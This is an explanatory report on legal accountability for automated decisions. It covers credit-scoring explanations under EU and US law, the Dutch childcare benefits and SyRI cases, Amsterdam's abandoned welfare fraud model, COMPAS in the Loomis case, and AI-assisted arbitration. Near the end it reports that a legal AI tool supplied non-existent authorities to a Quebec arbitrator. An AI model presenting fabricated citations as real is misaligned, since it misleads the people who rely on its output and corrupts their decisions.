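In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her automatically, even though her credit score was good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court had already found that the agency owed her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The CJEU had to decide what the agency must do in practice to provide it.

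The agency must explain to a person the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage. A general brochure about credit scoring would not meet this test, because it doesn't describe any particular person's data. The formula alone would not meet it either, because most people couldn't interpret it. The Court suggested that an agency could tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

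Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a country may not decide in advance that secrecy outweighs access. An agency that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the person may see. CK may never read the formula herself, but the authority or court can read it and order its disclosure. They may not be able to understand it, however, since Raji and colleagues found little technical expertise among regulators.

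### American adverse-action notices

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a bank generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough.

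With a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, the reasons come from simple arithmetic. One method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts is to compare the applicant's points with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this invented example the pass mark is 400:

| Factor | Average just above the pass mark | Her points | Difference |
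|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 172 | 150 | −22 |
| Income | 146 | 148 | +2 |
| Time at address | 86 | 92 | +6 |
| Total | 404 | 390 | −14 |

Her repayment history is the only factor on which she did worse than the comparison group, so the bank names it as the reason. The commentary doesn't require the bank to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

A neural network has no column of points to compare. A lender can estimate how much each input contributed with methods such as SHAP and LIME, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) warned banks in 2025 that these methods are likely to mislead them about which inputs mattered. The methods assume that inputs are unrelated, but inputs such as income and rent tend to rise together, and the methods can then attribute one input's influence to the other. The warning deserves some caution because it rests on research by the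 PRA's own staff that was unpublished when the PRA presented the results. If the warning is right, an American bank could meet the deadline for its notice but give the wrong reason.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives an applicant access to her credit data. If the bank relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It must also tell her that the agency didn't make the decision and cannot explain it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agency in the EU may have to explain the decision.

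### One refusal under both systems

The woman whose file contains a namesake's missed payment would fare quite well in the United States. Assume that the credit agency calculates her score and the bank sets the pass mark. The bank's notice gives her repayment history as a reason and names the agency. She orders her report, sees a debt to a lender she has never used, and disputes it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If the missed payment lowered her score by 25 points, her corrected score is 415, and she can apply again and pass. She can do all this without seeing the model because the error was in the data.

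In the EU, the bank must tell her which database it consulted if it refused her because of what it found there. She can then ask the agency for an explanation, which it must give if the bank draws strongly on its score. The agency can tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 25 points, and she can demand a correction under the GDPR. But the agency may not know the bank's minimum score, in which case only the bank can tell her that she was refused because of those 25 points. She gets a fuller explanation than the American notice offers, as long as the agency cooperates. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023.

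If the agent had misread her payslips, correcting the credit file would not help. An American notice might give insufficient income as the reason, and she could then ring the bank and discover that a job was missing. In the EU, Article 22 might not apply if the loan officer had really considered the case. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is broader because it covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing, and it lets the applicant ask the lender for an explanation and a human review. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for credit-scoring systems.

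But a right to an explanation is of little use if the bank has kept no record of how it reached the decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds in force. Suppliers may hold some of this information, but they may have replaced the model since. In this case, the bank could confirm that the credit model received an income of $1,900. Without a record of which payslips the agent opened, neither the bank nor an examiner with full legal power to inspect it could establish how the second job was left out.

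## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority demanded that parents repay benefits they had already spent on childcare, often without telling them what they had done wrong. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. A Dutch court, the national audit office and several groups of journalists have also examined other government algorithms, including one that Amsterdam built with the scandal in mind.

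### How a score became a debt

The Netherlands has helped parents pay for childcare through a national benefit since 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which reconstructs the fraud model from official documents, the state pays up to 96 per cent of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even a family that follows the rules may have to return some money.

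In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Its developers had compared past applications that officials judged correct with ones they judged incorrect. Each new application got points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could not see why the score was high. Applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores for that reason, although the Dutch government told Amnesty that using citizenship in this way did not make nationality a risk factor.

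Once the model selected a family, the authority suspended that family's payments. An official asked for more evidence but often would not say what was missing. If a parent had forgotten a signature, or had paid her share of the childcare bill late or only in part, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits.

Suppose childcare cost a low-income family €12,000 a year. The state paid €11,520 and the parents owed the other €480, but they paid only €300. Because they were €180 short, the authority demanded back the full €11,520. A high-income family that made the same mistake would have owed about €4,000, because it had received less. If an official had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, any debt above €3,000 automatically led to a finding of intent or gross negligence. Nobody checked this finding, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments.

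The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers and politicians raised the alarm long before ministers accepted that there was a serious problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh, and the scandal became widely known in 2018. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws later revealed that the authority also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters.

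In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, which can demand documents, published its findings on how the tax authority had used nationality. A parliamentary committee took evidence that year and reported in December that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It also found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and wrong information (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

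### What the model did, and what people did

The model discriminated in how it selected families for checks, but the law determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. The parents in the example would still have owed €11,520 if the tax authority had picked them by lottery. If the law had required them to pay only the missing €180, a high score would still have harmed families through an unfair check and a delayed payment, but it would not have bankrupted anyone. Amnesty doesn't claim that all the harm came from the discrimination it describes.

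The committee blamed the cabinet and parliament for a law that left no room for individual circumstances, and the finance ministry for its "all-or-nothing" approach. According to NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice years childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), the committee also criticised judges for applying the rules more rigidly than the law required. The tax authority also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

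Officials also discriminated independently of the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found tax staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud. This discrimination may also have affected the model. If officials checked some nationalities more closely, they would have found more mistakes among them, and a model trained on those mistakes would have given the same groups higher scores. Amnesty gives no figures for the size of this effect.

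An auditor who saw the model's list of inputs would have noticed the citizenship question at once. The repayment rules were the more expensive fault, but they were not in the model, so an auditor would have had to examine the whole decision system to find them.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the regulator's chairman on "unlawful processing with an algorithm". The regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, but payment has been slow. Courts also removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), although that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. Of 722 families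 that had asked for help, 23 had their children back home by early 2024.

### The court that could not check SyRI

In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on a different system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. SyRI linked records from tax offices, benefit agencies, municipalities and other public bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud. It could draw on 17 broad categories of data. The state could keep a "risk report" on someone for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued.

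The court agreed with the state that fraud was a serious problem and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to intrude on private life only if the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose, and the court could not establish whether this one was.

The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, while the claimants believed it used deep learning. The court could not tell who was right because the state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The state also said that inspectors had validated the indicators, but the court could not see how. The secrecy especially worried the court because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, where the system might come to associate poverty or an immigrant background with fraud. An official checked for false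 positives before a risk report was issued, but the court did not consider this enough because the method for the final selection was also secret.

The court held that the SyRI legislation gave nobody a way to verify that the system didn't discriminate, and that the state therefore could not justify the intrusion. As a result, the legislation lost its binding force. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, and the claimants didn't have to prove a bias that only the state could have measured.

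The state said it kept the model secret so that people would not change their behaviour to avoid detection. This is a reasonable worry. One indicator it mentioned was owning several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time, and someone who knew that could put the garages in a relative's name. But the court objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate". An independent body with confidential access to the model might have been such a safeguard. SyRI had only an advisory steering group, made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

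### Nine algorithms under audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, can examine systems that the public cannot see. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework for doing so. The government had no set of basic requirements of its own, so the court drew up the framework in consultation with government organisations. The framework covers ethics as well as technical quality. According to a summary by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a group of European public auditors, it ties each audit question to a particular risk.

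The auditors then applied it to nine algorithms, and three met all the basic requirements. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) says the auditors wanted a mix of types and policy fields, and chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. Because the algorithms were selected this way, the six failures can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms would fail.

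The algorithms also failed for different reasons. The police did not check for bias in their system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and could not verify that its assessments were correct. The agencies that handle housing benefits and state pensions had weak IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The three algorithms that passed included the one that decides whether someone is medically fit to drive, so an algorithm with serious consequences can meet the standard.

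The auditors could only make recommendations. The state secretary for digitisation promised to act on them. However, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and asks the responsible minister to intervene. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank, which runs the state pension, stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

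Two years later the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5 per cent of all the systems were in the public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the benefits inquiry (DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

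### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Smart Check, which Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications, did appear in the Algorithm Register. Its entry, titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), lists the Court of Audit's framework among the tools the city used to manage risks.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

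Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw. It describes a model that scored each welfare application on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features, and it left out sex, nationality and age. It trained the model on the results of 3,400 past investigations.

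The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse's figures for the first version, converted here to 1,000 applicants in each group, show why this was difficult:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the third, where it looks biased against Dutch ones. In this data, investigators had found grounds for investigation in about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When these rates differ between groups, improving a model on one measure of fairness tends to make it worse on another.

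Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. This choice is defensible, but even if the city had cut the non-Dutch figure from 177 to 137, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant with a sound application. The gap would have remained because fewer of the non-Dutch applications in the data were sound.

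The city tested the first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The system wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more weight to those with sound applications, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model learned between errors and the features non-Western applicants had in common, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared.

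The city also asked outsiders for their views. The consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still wanted the experiment stopped. It argued in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

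### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found more wrongful flags among applicants with children, a group the city hadn't checked.

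The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. MIT Technology Review, in an account republished by the Pulitzer Center, says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier results.

More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so the cut-off was probably too low. A higher cut-off would have fixed the excess of flags.

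Lighthouse does not claim to know why the bias reversed. Reweighting balances a model on the data its developers have, and the balance may not hold for new applicants with different assets, addresses or benefit histories. Investigators' judgements of what counts as an error were also partly subjective, as the city admitted. Chance may have contributed too. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of applicants overall, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22 per cent (about 1.7 standard deviations) about one time in ten.

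The journalists could investigate this because Amsterdam gave them the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, the journalists had far more information than the court had in the SyRI case.

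The public register was much less useful. The city last changed its entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it abandoned the model. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats most groups more equally and spots doubtful applications better than staff do. It doesn't give the pilot's results.

### Why the city stopped

The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

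Oversight arguably worked in Amsterdam, since the city looked for bias before the model could affect anyone, kept measuring after launch and stopped within months, whereas the tax authority had carried on for years. But nobody outside the city administration made it stop, and a less cautious official could have granted the extra year on the same results. The Participation Council had objected a year before the pilot but had no power to prevent it, and elected city councillors heard about the project only in the month the city had set for its launch.

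Critics such as Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, think it should never have automated the task. In his view, the city used every tool that responsible-AI experts recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because it judged people by data about past behaviour. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Bias tests could in principle have checked for that unfairness, but whether a city should score every applicant for suspicion is a political question. The critics seem right that the city asked the people affected about this too late and then ignored their answer.

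The applicants may not be better off now. Caseworkers are handling their applications again, and the city's own test found caseworkers' decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart has suggested building a model that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Its mistakes would be much less harmful, since a wrongly selected person would get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

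### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed using a simpler method than any of these risk models. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing, and produce a debt for benefits she had been entitled to. This was unlawful because her entitlement depended on her actual earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes how the scheme sent erroneous debts indiscriminately to already disadvantaged people. Anyone could have found the mistake by comparing the assumed income with a person's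 payslips, without auditing a model.

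## Risk scores at sentencing and AI-drafted arbitration awards

The Hague District Court rejected the SyRI legislation because the state would not let anyone check its risk model. Wisconsin's highest court, by contrast, ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, even though defendants could not see how the company calculated it. A few weeks before that ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of the score that people still argue about.

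### What ProPublica measured

Northpointe, now part of equivant, made COMPAS. The software calculates its scores from 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

ProPublica had neither the formula nor a way to run test cases through the software, so it had less than black-box access. But Florida has strong open-records laws, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the Broward County sheriff provided two years of scores for 18,610 people. The journalists kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them with court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new offence put her in jail within two years, and they treated a medium or high score as a prediction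 that she would reoffend.

The main comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. If only high scores count as flags, the ratio is about three to one.

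Northpointe based its defence on the last row, which showed that flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. It argued that a score therefore meant the same risk regardless of the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was how the score looked to judges, who were Northpointe's customers, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

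COMPAS was not very accurate by either side's figures. It ranked two defendants' risk correctly about 64 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Northpointe had described 70 per cent in its own study as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Only one in five people flagged as likely to commit a violent crime had a later violent offence on record.

The data also counted arrests rather than crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the first row overstates the real difference between the groups. ProPublica kept some reoffenders whom the county had scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, but dropped non-reoffenders in the same position. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake distorts the share of flagged people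 who reoffend, which was Northpointe's measure, but has little effect on the error rates in the second and third rows, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect score can deliver together when one group reoffends more often than the other. The reason is an identity that holds for any group and any tool:

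FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N, N × p people reoffend, and the tool flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

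Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of the first group reoffend, and 30 per cent of the second do.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 ≈ 0.17 |

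The flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, yet someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 while keeping its flags equally reliable, the tool would have to catch only 129 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool makes no wrong flags.

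In Broward County, base rates explain much, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had caught white reoffenders as often as Black ones, and its flags had been as reliable for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent, according to the identity. The actual rate was 23 per cent because the tool also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

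An auditor can report all of these rates but cannot tell from them which one should be equal. One good reason to start with the false positive rate is that a wrong flag harms the defendant. But equalizing that rate might require giving two defendants with the same risk different scores because of their race, which is a good reason not to do it. A legislature or a court has to settle this before an auditor can say whether COMPAS passes. The city of Amsterdam chose a measure of fairness for its welfare model before testing it.

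### What Eric Loomis could not see

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in 2013. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge referred to them when he ruled out probation.

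Loomis could read his scores and the answers behind them, but he couldn't see how the software weighted the answers or calculated the scores, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. He argued that he therefore couldn't check the accuracy of information used to sentence him. He also objected that the scores were based on group statistics and took account of his sex.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the answers, which came from him or from public records, and that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate. It also found that the score had not determined the sentence, since the judge gave other reasons for it and said he would have imposed it anyway.

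Being able to check the answers gave Loomis only a limited way to challenge his score. He could have corrected a wrong entry, just as a borrower who is refused a loan can dispute a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. But Northpointe had told ProPublica that its formula also included education and whether a defendant has a job, and Loomis could not argue that such a factor counted too much without knowing how much it counted.

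The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Judges may still use the score to help decide whether an offender can safely remain in the community under supervision. They will probably struggle to separate the permitted use from the prohibited one, because an offender who cannot safely remain in the community will usually go to prison.

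The court also required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
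- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not for use at sentencing.

These warnings are accurate, but a judge would struggle to act on them. Discounting a Black defendant's score, as the third warning seems to suggest, would have made the score a worse guide to risk in Broward County, where flagged Black defendants reoffended at least as often as flagged white ones. She also can't tell from the warning about secrecy whether the hidden weights are sound.

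Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote in a concurrence that a sentencing judge should put a meaningful process of reasoning about the score on the record. She was also troubled by how little the justices themselves understood COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court did not know enough to question the system it was reviewing, partly because it had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

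### Whether judges correct the score

*Loomis* relies on the judge to notice when a score is wrong. Field studies of how judges use risk scores have found mixed results.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether someone released before trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The preliminary results showed little overall effect on judges' bail decisions or defendants' later behaviour. There was weaker evidence that seeing the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

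Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that its use led to shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer sentences for people with high ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants whose scores were high because of their age. Youth is a traditional reason for leniency that a prediction of future crime doesn't take into account, though the judges' leniency could also be seen as a failure to follow the evidence.

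In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the available evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight required. They are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and when to override it. The policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame that official if something goes wrong, much as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. *Loomis* fits this description well, since the court could not examine the score but allowed it on the assumption that judges would handle it with care.

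Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

The best reply is that a flawed human check may still be better than none. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) returned to the Dane County trial and compared decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without it. This supports keeping the judge, but not the claim that the judge makes the score safe. It also raises the question of why the county needed the score. Results from bail decisions in one county may also be a poor guide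 to sentencing elsewhere.

In these studies, judges received a number or a recommendation. A generative model can also give the decision-maker a summary of the facts and a full set of reasons, which may make it harder for her to form her own view.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it, and courts normally enforce the resulting award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced that their "AI arbitrator" was open for use (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It takes two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the cases must also be of low value, without live witnesses or complex issues, and both sides must agree to use the tool. If either refuses, the case goes to a human arbitrator.

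The AAA and QuantumBlack, a part of McKinsey, built the system from more than 1,500 past construction awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure. Imagine that a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work and the main contractor says it never approved the work:

1. The subcontractor uploads its exhibits and legal authorities, the system drafts descriptions of them that it can edit, and the contractor files its response.
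2. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either side can object.
3. The system writes a summary of the case, and both sides check it and comment.
4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and confirms the structure for the legal analysis.
5. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, revises the draft if necessary, and issues the final award.

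Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the human arbitrator is responsible for the award. In theory, this arrangement is much better than the one Loomis faced. The parties know the documents and have opposing interests, so if the summary leaves out an email in which the contractor approved the work, the subcontractor will probably notice. They also see the summary before it can affect the result, whereas Loomis could only challenge a finished score.

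However, the parties comment before the legal analysis, and in the published descriptions of the procedure they don't get a similar chance to correct the draft award. If the system summarises the email correctly but misreads the contract clause on approvals, the human arbitrator has to catch the mistake. By the time she reads that analysis, she has already seen the system's recommended outcome and the reasons for it. The tool also saves more time the less of the file she rereads.

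The American Arbitration Association (AAA, 2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent for documents-only construction cases, based on its own early testing. As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA nevertheless planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute during the year. It could test how well arbitrators check the AI's drafts by planting errors in some of them, and publish how many the arbitrators catch.

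### Challenging an award that a machine helped write

A party who loses in arbitration has few ways to contest the result. Under US federal law, a court can set aside an award for corruption, bias or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded her powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of law or fact. If the subcontractor in the example lost because both the system and the arbitrator misread the approvals clause, it would probably have no remedy.

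The first publicly reported annulment of an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning came in Quebec in April 2026 and did not involve the AAA's tool. A privately run care facility claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the sole arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was late. The only legal authorities he relied on for his own analysis did not exist. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), they included a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award.

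The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The court inferred from the award that he had delegated part of the decision. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and his may be true. But the court treated the fault as serious, and one reason it gave was that he might have changed his mind if he had looked for the cases and failed to find them. The court refused to review whether he was right about the deadline.

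Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court based its judgment on the parties' agreement, which required the arbitrator they had chosen to decide the case himself. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for help and said that not every false citation would justify annulment.

The reasoning would help a party much less against the AAA's tool, because both sides agree that a machine will draft the award. A party could still complain if the human arbitrator signed the draft without the promised review, but would have trouble proving it. In Quebec, the false citations were evidence against the arbitrator. A system that cites only real cases would not leave such evidence, even if the arbitrator never read them, and an arbitrator's deliberations are normally secret. A log of when the arbitrator opened the exhibits and what she changed in the draft would be much better evidence,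 if the court could get it.

In other countries, a party challenging an award would need different arguments. Mayer Brown says that in France only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a party could seek annulment by showing that the AI had really made the decision. In England, a tribunal that relies on invented cases without letting the parties address them may breach its duty of fairness, but the challenger must also show that the outcome might well have been different.

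### Rule 707

American courts have a related problem when one side offers AI output as evidence at trial. If an expert witness relies on the output, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to check that her methods are reliable. But a police officer might run facial recognition software and present the match without knowing how the software works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to the officer's testimony, and cross-examining him would reveal little about the software.

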